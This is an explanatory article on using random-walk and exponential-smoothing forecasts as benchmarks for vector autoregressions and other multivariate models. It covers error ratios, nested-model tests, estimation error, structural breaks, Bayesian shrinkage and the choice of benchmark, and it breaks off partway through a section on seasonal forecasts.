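# Random-walk and exponential-smoothing benchmarks for judging multivariate forecasts

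## What the benchmarks are and what it means to beat them

A multivariate forecasting model predicts several related series together, so that the past of each series can help to forecast the others. Economists build such models for exchange rates, commodity prices, inflation, output and interest rates. The models take work to build and have many coefficients to estimate, so economists usually check whether they are worth the effort by comparing their forecasts with ones that take almost no effort to produce. The two most common simple methods are the random walk and exponential smoothing. A random walk implies a forecast of no change, so the forecast for next month is this month's value. Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values, giving more weight to recent ones. The multivariate model being tested is called the candidate model, and the simple forecast it has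 to beat is the benchmark.

Forecasting models do not always beat the benchmark. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that the leading economic models of exchange rates forecast no better than a random walk, and economists have argued over that result ever since.

### A small multivariate model

The commonest multivariate model is the vector autoregression (VAR), which regresses each series on past values of all the series. In OTexts' *Vector autoregressions*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, the example is household consumption and income. Higher income raises consumption, but the influence also runs the other way. When the Australian government sent out cash payments in December 2008, shops reported strong sales, and incomes then rose. An ordinary regression of consumption on income leaves out that return path. A VAR has one equation for each series, and with two series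 and one lag it looks like this:

y₁(t) = c₁ + a₁₁ y₁(t−1) + a₁₂ y₂(t−1) + e₁(t)

y₂(t) = c₂ + a₂₁ y₁(t−1) + a₂₂ y₂(t−1) + e₂(t)

Here y₁ might be consumption growth and y₂ income growth. The c's are constants, the a's are coefficients that the forecaster estimates by least squares, and the e's are unpredictable errors, which may be correlated within a period. The coefficient a₁₂ is the weight on last quarter's income growth in the equation for this quarter's consumption growth.

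To forecast, one sets the errors to zero and puts the latest data into the equations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the consumption equation has a constant of 0.2 and coefficients of 0.3 on last quarter's consumption growth and 0.2 on last quarter's income growth. In the income equation, the corresponding numbers are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. If the latest growth rates are 1.0% for consumption and 0.5% for income, the forecast for next quarter's consumption growth is 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6%, and the forecast for income growth is 0.65%. For the quarter after that, the forecaster puts these two forecasts into the same equations as if they were data and gets 0.51% and 0.465%. This step can be repeated as far ahead as needed, but any error in the estimated coefficients enters each time.

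This model has six coefficients, while the no-change forecast has none. In general, a VAR with K series and p lags has K + pK² coefficients, so five series with three lags need 80. OTexts warns that more coefficients bring more estimation error into the forecast.

A model with 80 coefficients can fit past data closely even if it can't forecast, so a close fit is poor evidence of forecasting ability. Forecasters rely on out-of-sample forecasts instead. They choose a forecast origin, the date at which the forecast is made, and estimate the model using only data available by then. They forecast the value h periods later, where h is the horizon, and compare the forecast with what happened. They can run this test on past data by withholding everything after the origin when they estimate the model. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, distinguish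 a fixed origin, which gives one set of forecasts, from a rolling origin, which moves forward through the data and gives many.

### Why an error figure needs a reference point

Out-of-sample errors are still hard to interpret by themselves. The usual summary is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between outcome and forecast. Its size depends on the units of the series and how much the series happened to move.

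Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting published in 2021, was tested on daily exchange rates, among other data. Its published MSE was 0.197 at 96 days ahead and 1.447 at 720 days. Few readers could say whether those figures are good, and the original paper compared them with other complex models but not with the no-change forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues added that forecast and found it more accurate than Autoformer at all four horizons, with an MSE of 0.078 at 96 days and 0.817 at 720. A later network, FiLM, had a published MSE of 0.727 at 720 days, which is lower than that of the no-change forecast. But when Hewamalage and colleagues ran FiLM's published code five times, they got MSEs between 1.100 and 1.491, so the apparent win was probably chance.

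Measures of fit can mislead in the same way. On a random walk, the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes may be close to 1 even though the changes are unpredictable, because each value is close to the one before it. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) bases evaluation on the need to test a method against reasonable alternatives. Comparing a VAR with another VAR that has one more lag is a weak test if both forecast worse than assuming no change.

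### The four simple forecasts

The value of a series at date t is y(t), the forecast origin is T, and the forecast made at T of the value h periods later is ŷ(T+h).

The **no-change forecast**, which many authors call the naive forecast, is the last observed value at every horizon:

ŷ(T+h) = y(T)

The no-change forecast follows from the random walk, the model y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t), in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable change that averages zero. Under this model, the best forecast of every future value is the present one. A forecaster can still use the no-change forecast as a benchmark without believing that the series is a random walk.

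A **random walk with drift** adds a constant average change per period. The estimate of the drift is the average of the past changes, and since the intermediate values cancel when one adds the changes up, only the first and last observations matter:

ŷ(T+h) = y(T) + h × [y(T) − y(1)] / (T − 1)

This amounts to drawing a straight line through the first and last points and extending it, so the result can depend heavily on where the data begin.

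For series with a yearly or weekly pattern there is the **seasonal no-change forecast**, the last value from the same season: next January's forecast is last January's value. With m seasons in a cycle,

ŷ(T+h) = y(T + h − m(k+1)), where k is the whole-number part of (h − 1)/m.

The k is there for horizons longer than one cycle, where the forecast goes on repeating the latest full cycle.

**Simple exponential smoothing** rests on an estimated level, ℓ(t), which moves by a fixed share of each forecast error:

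ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + α [y(t) − ℓ(t−1)]

ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(T)

The share α (alpha) is the smoothing parameter, and the bracket is the latest one-step forecast error, since ℓ(t−1) was the forecast of y(t). *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the same rule as α times the new value plus (1 − α) times the old forecast. Substituting earlier forecasts into this form gives weights of α on the latest value, α(1 − α) on the one before, α(1 − α)² on the one before that, and so on. The weights shrink by a constant factor, which is why the method is called exponential. The forecaster must choose or estimate α and the starting level ℓ(0). The forecast is flat across horizons and suits only series without trend or seasonality, according to *Simple exponential smoothing*, from the same online textbook as the consumption and income example.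 The method is the simplest of the nine in OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*; the others add a trend, a damped trend or a seasonal pattern.

If α = 1, the rule becomes ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + y(t) − ℓ(t−1) = y(t). The level is then the last observation, so exponential smoothing gives the same no-change forecast as the random walk. As α approaches 0, the level barely moves from its starting value, regardless of the data. The random-walk benchmark is therefore a special case of exponential smoothing, and α is the share of the latest forecast error that the forecaster treats as lasting.

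Suppose a series has the values 100, 102, 101 and 105 in the four quarters of one year. The no-change forecast is 105. The average change is (105 − 100)/3, or about 1.67, so the drift forecast is 106.7 one step ahead and 108.3 two steps ahead. If the series had begun at 103 instead of 100, the two-step drift forecast would have been 106.3. For smoothing with α = 0.5 and a starting level of 100, the level stays at 100 after the first value and rises to 101 after the second. It stays at 101 after the third value, which matched its forecast, and then rises by half of the last error of 4 to reach 103.

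| Forecast from the values 100, 102, 101, 105 | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Random walk with drift | 106.7 | 108.3 | 113.3 |
| Seasonal no change (four seasons) | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| Simple exponential smoothing (α = 0.5) | 103 | 103 | 103 |

The no-change forecast is 105 because it keeps all of the last jump. Smoothing gives 103 because it keeps only half. Keeping half is sensible if part of the jump was temporary noise, but it makes the forecast less accurate if none of it was.

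### Error ratios

Forecasters compare a candidate with a benchmark by dividing the candidate's error measure by the benchmark's, for the same series, origins and horizon. A ratio below 1 means the candidate is more accurate. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), so the RMSE ratio is the square root of the MSE ratio. The two ratios are easy to confuse. An RMSE ratio of 0.90 and an MSE ratio of 0.81 describe the same performance, though they look like gains of 10% and 19%.

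The four-number series again gives an example, this time with smoothing as the candidate. From origins at the first, second and third values, the no-change forecasts of the next value are 100, 102 and 101. The errors are 2, −1 and 4, and the MSE is 21/3 = 7. The smoothing forecasts are 100, 101 and 101, with errors of 2, 0 and 4 and an MSE of 20/3, about 6.67. The MSE ratio is 0.95 and the RMSE ratio is 0.98. Three forecasts are too few to be evidence that smoothing is better, and a single different outcome could reverse the result. For Autoformer's published results, the MSE ratio against the no-change forecast is about 2.5 at 96 days and 1.8 at 720.

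Dividing by the benchmark's error removes the units and adjusts for how much the series moved. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, observe that series are harder to predict when they change a lot over the horizon, and they find the random walk attractive as a benchmark because it is simple and easy to interpret. The ratio of a forecast's RMSE to the random walk's goes back to the economist Henri Theil and is often called Theil's U, or U2. According to Estima's *Forecast performance*, a manual for econometric software, this ratio is a standard part of forecasting with VARs, and the program computes it separately for each variable and horizon.

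"Theil's U" is also the name of another statistic, U1, which runs from 0 to 1 and involves no benchmark. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example in which U1 and U2 rank two sets of forecasts differently. The series alternates between −1 and 1. Forecasts of zero in nearly every period miss by about 1, while forecasts of three times the actual value miss by 2 every time. U2 correctly ranks the zero forecasts as better, with a value of 0.50 against 1.00 for the others. U1 reverses the ranking, with 0.96 for the zero forecasts and 0.50 for the others.

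*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) defines a related measure, the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the out-of-sample errors by the average one-step error of the no-change forecast within the data used for fitting. A candidate with a value of 2 at a horizon of twelve months may therefore still have beaten the no-change forecast at that horizon.

### Three meanings of "adds value"

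When people say that a model adds value, most mean that it lowers errors on individual series, which is what the error ratios measure. Business forecasters call this forecast value added. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines it as the change in an accuracy measure due to one step of the forecasting process. He starts with the no-change forecast, which he compares to the placebo in a drug trial. In his illustration, the no-change forecast has an average percentage error of 50%, the statistical model lowers it to 40%, and managers' adjustments raise it to 42%. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites Steve Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts did not improve on the no-change forecast.

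A forecast can beat a benchmark on average and still lose to it on some series. At Newell Rubbermaid, a consumer-goods company that Gilliland describes, the statistical forecast was five percentage points more accurate than the no-change forecast on average, but considerably worse for many products. A VAR can likewise beat the benchmark on average by forecasting one of its series well and the rest badly, so a single ratio for the whole system is a poor substitute for one per series.

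A candidate can also beat a benchmark by giving a **better joint forecast distribution**, which assigns probabilities to all the series' values together and includes how their errors move together. In the general VAR described in *Vector Autoregressions tsa.vector_ar*, part of the documentation for the statsmodels statistical software library, the covariance matrix of the errors contains this information. Suppose that a candidate and a benchmark make identical forecasts for two series, so every error ratio is exactly 1. Each forecast error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which the candidate accounts for but the benchmark ignores by treating the errors as independent. The error in the sum of the two series has a standard deviation of √3.6, about 1.9, but the benchmark puts it at √2, about 1.4. The candidate is therefore more useful to someone exposed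 to the sum, although comparing the series one at a time would not show this.

**Predictive information that does not yet lower errors** arises with nested models, where one model is the other with some coefficients fixed. The random walk is nested in a VAR for the levels of the series, because the VAR reduces to it when each series' coefficient on its own last value is 1 and all other coefficients are 0. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, start from the case in which the smaller model is true. The larger model then estimates coefficients whose true values are zero, and the errors in those estimates add noise to its forecasts. Its MSE should therefore be higher than the smaller model's, not equal to it.

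A little algebra shows what follows. Let e be the benchmark's error and d the candidate's forecast minus the benchmark's, so that the candidate's error is e − d. Then

candidate's MSE = benchmark's MSE − 2 × average of (e × d) + average of d²

If the candidate's departures from the benchmark are pure noise, the average of e × d is about zero, and the candidate's MSE is higher than the benchmark's by about the average of d². If the departures tend to be in the right direction, the average of e × d is positive, and the candidate contains predictive information. But its MSE is lower than the benchmark's only when that average exceeds half the average of d². With a benchmark MSE of 1, an average d² of 0.10 and an average e × d of 0.03, the MSE ratio is 1 − 0.06 + 0.10 = 1.04, so the candidate's forecasts are worse even though they contain predictive information.

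Clark and West adjust the MSE comparison for this noise, so a candidate can pass their test with a ratio above 1. Whether that counts as success depends on the question. Clark and McCracken's survey *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (2011) distinguishes accuracy with the true, unknown coefficients from accuracy with the estimated ones. An economist who wants to know whether income helps to predict consumption is asking about the true coefficients. Someone who must publish a forecast has only the estimated ones, and if the ratio is 1.04, would do better to publish the benchmark until more data make the estimates less noisy.

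## Why such simple forecasts are hard to beat

The no-change forecast uses only the last observation, but models that use more information find it hard to beat for four reasons. In markets, traders have already used much of that information to set today's price. Having to estimate a model's coefficients makes its forecasts less accurate. Economies change, which hurts models built on old averages more than forecasts that follow the latest data. And many of the VARs that forecast well do so by staying close to a random walk, which limits how much they can improve on it.

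### Prices that already contain the news

If traders know that a price will rise tomorrow, they buy today, and the price rises today instead. Tomorrow's change then depends on news that nobody has yet. Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015) gives this idea a mathematical form. Take a futures contract, which fixes a price now for delivery later. Suppose that its price F(t) always equals the value that traders expect the good to have at delivery, given what they know at date t. Tomorrow's price will be tomorrow's expectation of the same value. Traders who use their information well can't expect to revise their view upwards, because they would already have revised it. So

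expected value at t of F(t+1) = F(t)

A series is a martingale if its expected next value, given its history, is its current value. The no-change forecast then has the lowest mean squared error. Samuelson shows that next period's price change is uncorrelated with earlier ones. He then allows for a constant average percentage gain, which corresponds to adding drift. The size of the changes may still be predictable, since turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, but this doesn't help forecast their direction.

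The argument has limits even for assets. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, points out that asset prices in a competitive market need not be martingales. For instance, investors want compensation for risk, and if that compensation varies predictably, so do returns. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* notes that traders can remove a predictable fall only if they can sell short (sell borrowed shares) as easily as they can buy. Under the New York Stock Exchange rules it describes, the lender of the shares kept the proceeds of a short sale and paid no interest on them, so some predictable falls could persist. The argument also does not apply directly to inflation or GDP, which nobody trades.

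Market efficiency does not explain why exchange rates look so much like random walks, because it implies predictable changes whenever interest rates differ. If American interest rates are two percentage points above foreign ones, the dollar should fall by about 2% over the year in an efficient market. Otherwise investors could expect to profit from holding dollars.

### When a true model implies a near-random walk

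Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, offer one. They start from a standard type of model in which the exchange rate depends on present and expected future "fundamentals", such as the difference between two countries' money supplies. In its simplest form,

s(t) = (1 − b) × [x(t) + b × expected x(t+1) + b² × expected x(t+2) + …]

where s is the logarithm of the exchange rate, x is the fundamental and b is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The present value of x has a weight of 1 − b. If b is 0.5, the present counts for half of the total. If b is 0.97, it counts for 3%, and expectations about the future make up the rest.

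Engel and West prove that if some shocks to the fundamental x are permanent, the exchange rate comes arbitrarily close to a random walk as the discount factor b approaches 1, even if x itself is not a random walk. Temporary movements in x have little effect on a sum that extends far into the future, so permanent movements dominate, and people revise their estimates of the permanent movements only when news arrives.

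Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, illustrate the theorem with a fundamental whose changes are partly predictable. Each change is φ times the previous change plus a new shock ε(t). The change in the exchange rate is then

s(t) − s(t−1) = [φ(1 − b)/(1 − bφ)] × [x(t−1) − x(t−2)] + [1/(1 − bφ)] × ε(t)

Only the first term is predictable, and it shrinks to nothing as b approaches 1. With φ = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

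| Discount factor b | Weight on the last change in the fundamental | Predictable share of the variance of exchange-rate changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.33% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03% |

Estimates of how strongly money demand responds to interest rates imply a b of 0.97 to 0.98 for quarterly data. The observed fundamentals also fit the example fairly well, since the correlation between successive changes is below 0.5 for nearly all of them. Engel and West calculate that even at b = 0.9, a researcher would need about 1,600 quarters of data to detect the correlation between successive exchange-rate changes, compared with about 55 at b = 0.5.

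An economist could therefore have the true model of the exchange rate and still fail to beat the no-change forecast, so losing to the random walk does not refute a model. It doesn't support the model either, since many wrong models would lose too. Engel and West looked for support by testing whether past exchange-rate changes help predict fundamentals, as they should if exchange rates reflect expectations about fundamentals. Of 36 tests on six dollar exchange rates from 1974 to 2001, 12 were significant at the 10% level. When they tested whether fundamentals predict exchange rates, only two of 36 were. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in each set, so 12 is suggestive, though Engel and West are cautious about it.

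The same data also fit another explanation, that exchange rates mostly follow unobserved influences that are themselves close to random walks. In that case, money supplies and incomes may matter little. Engel and West accept this possibility, and in *Accounting for Exchange Rate Variability in Present-Value Models* they allow for both explanations at once. Nason and Rogers, in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: A Generalization*, extend the theorem to a larger class of models of whole economies. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: A General Equilibrium Exploration* (2021) argues that in a complete two-country model, a discount factor of 1 also implies that the two countries share consumption risk perfectly, which countries don't do in reality. This weakens the theorem as an account of actual exchange rates, but losing to a random walk is still weak evidence against a model that itself implies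 one.

### The cost of estimating coefficients

Modeling a predictable component improves a forecast only if the gain in accuracy exceeds the loss from errors in the estimated coefficients. To see how large the component has to be, let V be the average squared one-period change in a series, which is the MSE of the no-change forecast one step ahead. Suppose a model with its true coefficients would remove a share R² of this error, leaving (1 − R²)V.

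The forecaster doesn't know the true coefficients and estimates K of them by least squares from T observations. Errors in the estimates add noise to the forecasts, the same noise that the Clark–West test allows for. In standard regression theory, the added variance is (1 − R²)V × x′(X′X)⁻¹x, where x holds the K predictor values at the forecast origin and X holds their values in the T past periods. Over those past periods, x′(X′X)⁻¹x adds up to exactly K, so its average is K/T. If the forecast origin is a typical period, then

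MSE ratio ≈ (1 − R²)(1 + K/T)

The first factor is the gain from predictability and the second is the cost of estimation. The ratio equals 1 when

R² = K/(T + K)

With four coefficients and 120 observations, the model breaks even if it can explain 4/124, or 3.2%, of the squared changes. A VAR with eight series and three lags has 25 coefficients in each equation, counting the constant. With 80 observations, or 20 years of quarterly data, it has to explain 25/105, or 24%, to break even. The last column below shows the results if the true share is 5%.

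| Coefficients per equation (K) | Observations (T) | Break-even R² | MSE ratio if the true R² is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 3.2% | 0.98 |
| 16 | 240 | 6.3% | 1.01 |
| 25 | 320 | 7.2% | 1.02 |
| 25 | 80 | 24% | 1.25 |

All four models contain the same amount of true information about the future, but only the smallest one beats the benchmark.

Suppose an economist in the exchange-rate example knows the exact form of the model and has to estimate only one coefficient. According to the formula, with φ = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the model would break even after 300 quarters, or 75 years. With b = 0.97, it would need about 3,300 quarters, or more than 800 years.

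The formula is a first-order approximation for one-step forecasts. It assumes that the model has the right form, that its coefficients are constant and that K is small compared with T. The last assumption fails for the eight-series VAR. For example, if the predictors were independent and normally distributed, estimating 25 coefficients from 80 observations would raise the expected squared forecast error by about 46%, compared with 31% under the formula, and the break-even R² would be about 32%. The formula is therefore more likely to understate how hard it is for large models to beat the simple forecasts.

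Estimation error also explains why adding weak predictors harms forecasts. In *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models*, Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2020) give a similar expression for a Bayesian VAR, in which the forecast variance is the variance of the shocks multiplied by the sum of 1 and a term for uncertainty about the coefficients. Slight uncertainty about each of thousands of irrelevant coefficients can add up to dominate the model's forecasts.

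### When the level shifts

The discussion so far has assumed constant coefficients, but a tax reform, a new monetary policy or a financial crisis can move the level around which a series fluctuates. Suppose that unemployment has averaged 5% for years, then jumps to 8% and stays near that level. A model estimated on the earlier data might forecast that half of any gap from 5% will close each period. With unemployment near 8%, its forecasts will be about 6.5%, or 1.5 points too low, until someone changes the model. The no-change forecast misses the jump by 3 points, but its errors average zero from the next period on.

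Simple exponential smoothing lies between the two. With a smoothing parameter of 0.5, its average error halves each period, from 3 points to 1.5 and then 0.75. A forecaster may accept this slower recovery because smoothing reacts less to temporary noise. It is also the best possible forecast when the data follow a local-level model, which is a random-walk level plus such noise.

Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a general theory of this problem in the late 1990s. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) applies it to models that pull series back towards an estimated long-run relationship. These include VARs and most regression models in economics. In Hendry's example, based on British money demand, a series closes a tenth of its gap from equilibrium each quarter, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.015. The equilibrium then rises by 0.5.

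After the shift, the series starts to climb towards the new equilibrium, while the model keeps predicting a return to the old one. Its one-step forecasts are too low by 0.05 on average, more than three times the standard deviation of the shocks, and this bias does not go away with time. For forecasts of the level many quarters ahead, the bias grows to 0.5. Hendry compares the model with a simple rule that forecasts the same change as last period. The table also includes the no-change forecast, whose bias follows from the same equation if the series has no average growth.

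| Quarter after the shift | Equilibrium model, not re-estimated | No change | Same change as last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.045 | −0.005 |
| 11 | 0.050 | 0.017 | −0.002 |
| 21 | 0.050 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

*Average one-step error (outcome minus forecast).*

None of the methods can predict the shift, so all three make equally large errors in the first quarter. The no-change forecast recovers slowly here because the series takes years to reach its new level. It recovers at once only when the whole shift happens in one period, as in the unemployment example.

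Following the latest data makes forecasts less accurate in calm periods. For a series that varies independently around a constant average, the no-change forecast has twice the MSE of a forecast equal to that average, because its error includes the noise in the last observation as well as the noise in the next. After a shift, the old average is the worse forecast only if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. The no-change forecast also carries forward any one-off spike or measurement error in the latest observation. Castle and Clements's *Robust approaches to forecasting* includes both problems in its comparison of adaptive methods with equilibrium models.

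The level-shift argument for the benchmarks is weaker when large shifts are rare. Hendry argues that differencing is less worthwhile for higher-frequency data, which have fewer shifts per observation. A forecaster can also adapt the candidate model. Re-estimating Hendry's model on data from after the break would reduce the estimated pull towards equilibrium to zero, leaving a model in changes, much like a random walk with drift. Hendry instead proposes differencing the estimated model, which removes the outdated equilibrium from the forecast but keeps the estimated links between the series. A VAR that forecasts worse than the no-change benchmark after a crisis may therefore have useful links between series but an outdated average.

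### Models that shrink towards the random walk

Forecasters' usual remedy for estimation error in VARs starts from the random walk. A Bayesian VAR combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible different coefficient values are before the data are considered. Under the **Minnesota prior**, which Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Christopher Sims developed in the 1980s, the most plausible system is a set of separate random walks. The prior mean is 1 for the coefficient on each series' own last value and 0 for all other lag coefficients. Longer lags usually have tighter priors around zero.

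A tightness parameter controls how far the data can move the estimates away from these values. For a single coefficient, the result is a weighted average:

estimate = w × least-squares estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

The weight w on the least-squares estimates rises with the amount of information in the data and falls as the prior becomes tighter. Suppose least squares gives a coefficient of 0.90 on a series' own last value and 0.20 on another series. These become 0.95 and 0.10 with w = 0.5, and 0.99 and 0.02 with w = 0.1. In the limiting case of w = 0, the VAR is a set of random walks and gives the same no-change forecast as the benchmark, apart from any drift in the constant.

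For series already in growth rates, the prior mean for the own-lag coefficient is usually 0, as in the model of Hauzenberger and colleagues. This is still a random-walk prior, because unpredictable growth implies a random walk in the level. *A Nine-Variable Probabilistic Macroeconomic Forecasting Model* refines the prior for data that are averages over a period, centring it on the process that results from averaging a continuous random walk over time.

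Shrinkage can turn a losing model into a winning one. In the earlier example of nested models, the MSE ratio was 1 − 2 × 0.03 + 0.10 = 1.04. If the forecaster keeps only a share w of each departure from the benchmark, the ratio becomes

1 − 2w × 0.03 + w² × 0.10

At w = 0.3 this is 0.991, so the forecaster now beats the no-change forecast, but by less than 1%. Choosing w is harder in practice, because the forecaster doesn't know the two averages when making the forecast.

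The evidence for this kind of shrinkage is fairly good. In *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, Sims, Litterman and Doan (1986) applied it to ten macroeconomic variables. Their out-of-sample forecasts were more accurate than those from equations that used only each variable's own past. The prior weakened the links between variables, but considerable interaction remained. Beauchemin and Zaman attribute much of the renewed interest in Bayesian VARs to the strong forecasting record of versions of this prior.

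Sometimes the data favour almost complete shrinkage. In a single-series example from Estima's course notes on vector autoregressions, the search for the tightness that gives the best forecasts starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.0027, where the autoregression is practically a random walk. A Bayesian VAR with such a tight prior would have an error ratio very close to 1 whether or not the other series contained useful information, so a reader needs to know the tightness as well as the ratio.

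### A test on artificial data

With real data, it is hard to tell whether a VAR lost because there was nothing to predict, because its coefficients were poorly estimated or because the economy changed. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinStressTS*, avoid this problem by generating the data. They built 30 artificial markets, each with 50 related series and 2,000 periods, that differ in features such as volatility, extreme events and sudden regime changes. They trained models on the first 60% of each history, then used them to forecast one step ahead with the coefficients fixed.

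The target variable in this test is the return, the change in an asset's price, and the "naive" forecast repeats the last return. A random walk in prices instead implies a forecast return of zero, or of the average return if there is drift. Repeating the last return is a poor forecast when returns are unpredictable, because its error contains two independent shocks, one from each period. Its typical error is then √2, or about 1.41, times that of forecasting the average.

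The results match this calculation closely. The table shows the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the returns. AR(1) is an autoregression that uses only a series' own last value.

| Artificial market | Last return | AR(1) | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility clustering, baseline | 1.127 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Heavy tails | 1.100 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Strong regimes | 0.903 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
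| Persistent regimes | 0.711 | 0.636 | 0.652 |

In the baseline market, the last-return forecast has 1.41 times the error of the AR(1). Average returns are constant there, so past returns don't help predict the next one. For normally distributed returns, always forecasting the average would give an error of about 0.80, and the AR(1) does no better. Autoformer, the neural network from the previous section, had an error of 0.863, which is well below that of the last-return forecast but still worse than always forecasting the average.

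Repeating the last return as the forecast works better when returns are more persistent. Its MSE is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of returns, where ρ is the correlation between successive returns, so it beats forecasting the average return only if ρ is above 0.5. In the market with persistent regimes, it was more accurate than four of the seven more elaborate models, including Autoformer.

Comparing the AR(1) with the VAR is a cleaner test of estimation error. The AR(1) had a lower error than the VAR in all 30 markets. If the VAR used one lag, it had 51 coefficients per equation and 1,200 training observations. By the formula, when there is nothing to predict, its MSE should then be about 4% higher than the AR(1)'s, and its absolute error about 2% higher. In the five markets with volatility clustering, the VAR's error was 1.7% to 2.3% higher.

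In the regime markets, all 50 series share a hidden regime that changes their average returns, so each series' latest return contains a little information about the others that the VAR could use. The VAR still lost in all five of these markets, though by only about 1% in the one with strong regimes.

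## Choosing the right no-change forecast

Repeating the last return was easy to beat in the artificial markets because it assumed no change in returns rather than in prices. Tests on real data can go wrong in less obvious ways. The forecaster has to decide whether to add drift, work in levels or logarithms, and allow for seasonality, and which observation to treat as the last one. When the data are monthly averages of daily prices, replacing last month's average with the last day's price can cut the benchmark's one-month MSE almost in half, a reduction that few candidate models match.

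### Drift or no drift

The no-change forecast suits a random walk whose changes average zero, but many series grow. The Dow Jones index of American share prices rose more than a hundredfold over the twentieth century, and according to *Selection of future events from a time series*, its monthly average went up in 58.6% of months.

When a series tends to grow, the no-change forecast is too low on average, and the shortfall increases with the horizon. A VAR with a constant in each equation can account for this growth, so it can beat the no-change forecast even if the series don't help predict one another. Growth also inflates scores for predicting direction. Someone who predicted a rise in the Dow every month would have been right 58.6% of the time, so a model's 58% success rate is not evidence of skill.

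The case against drift is that the forecaster has to estimate it. Suppose that a series has a true drift of μ per month, that its monthly changes have a variance of σ² and that the forecaster averages N past changes. Then

MSE without drift = hσ² + h²μ²

MSE with estimated drift = hσ² + h²σ²/N

The term hσ² comes from the unpredictable changes between the forecast origin and the target date. Leaving out the drift adds a squared bias, while estimating it adds the variance of the estimate. Including the estimated drift therefore improves the forecast when μ is larger than its standard error, σ/√N. The horizon affects the size of the gain or loss but not this condition. With a drift of 0.4% a month and a standard deviation of 4%, the forecaster needs more than 100 months of data before including drift helps.

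| True drift per month | Months of past data | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | 60 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 60 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| 0.4% | 240 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| None | 240 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

*MSE with estimated drift divided by MSE without drift, if monthly changes have a standard deviation of 4%.*

A random-walk forecast of consumer prices needs drift because these prices rise steadily and fluctuate little, but a forecast of commodity prices usually doesn't. Baumeister and Kilian (2011), in *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, use a random walk with drift to fill in missing months of the American consumer price index, but their benchmark for the oil price has no drift. *What drives the European carbon market?* (2024) reports that adding drift did not make the benchmark more accurate for monthly, inflation-adjusted carbon prices in the European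 Union. Twelve months ahead, the forecast with drift got the direction of change right less than half the time.

Wrongly omitting or adding drift makes the candidate look better as the horizon lengthens, so a forecaster can't detect the mistake from the error ratio alone. The benchmark's average error is more informative. If a no-change forecast is too low at most origins, by an amount that grows in proportion to the horizon, the series needs drift. A forecaster who is unsure can report both versions. For the logarithm of a share price, the drift version amounts to forecasting the historical mean return, the usual benchmark for stock returns.

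### Levels or logarithms

Without drift, the no-change forecast is the same in levels and in logarithms, because converting the last logarithm back gives the last value. With drift, the forecast grows by a constant amount in levels and by a constant percentage in logarithms. If a price has risen from 100 to 200 over ten years, drift in levels adds 10 a year and gives a forecast of 300 ten years from now. Drift in logarithms adds 7.2% a year and gives 400. For series that grow by compounding, such as prices and GDP, a forecast with drift in levels falls further behind each year, so a candidate model in logarithms will seem to beat it at long horizons.

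The choice between levels and logarithms also affects how much each error counts. In levels, a 10% miss when oil costs $100 a barrel adds 25 times as much to the MSE as a 10% miss when it costs $20, whereas in logarithms the two count equally. Baumeister and Kilian specify their models in logarithms but convert the forecasts back before scoring them, because policymakers care about the price itself. This is reasonable, but it gives a lot of weight to periods of high prices. At the one-month horizon, much of their best model's advantage over the benchmark came from 2008 to 2010, when the oil price rose and fell sharply. If a model beats the benchmark in levels but not in logarithms, the difference is probably due to a few such episodes.

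Converting back from logarithms introduces a small bias. If the logarithm follows a random walk with normally distributed changes and no drift, today's price is the median of the future price, but the mean is higher because a price can more than double but can't fall below zero. If monthly changes have a standard deviation of 8%, the mean is about 4% above today's price after a year. Correcting for this would lower the MSE by less than 2%. A candidate that converts its forecasts in the same way has the same bias, so the comparison becomes unfair only if the forecaster corrects one and not the other.

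### Seasonal or not

A series with a strong yearly pattern, such as retail sales, may call for the seasonal no-change forecast. The drawback is that its starting value can be almost a year old. Suppose a series is the sum of a random walk, whose monthly changes have a variance of σ², and a fixed seasonal pattern. Let S(h) be the average squared difference between the seasonal effects of months that are h apart. For horizons up to twelve months,

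MSE of the no-change forecast = hσ² + S(h)

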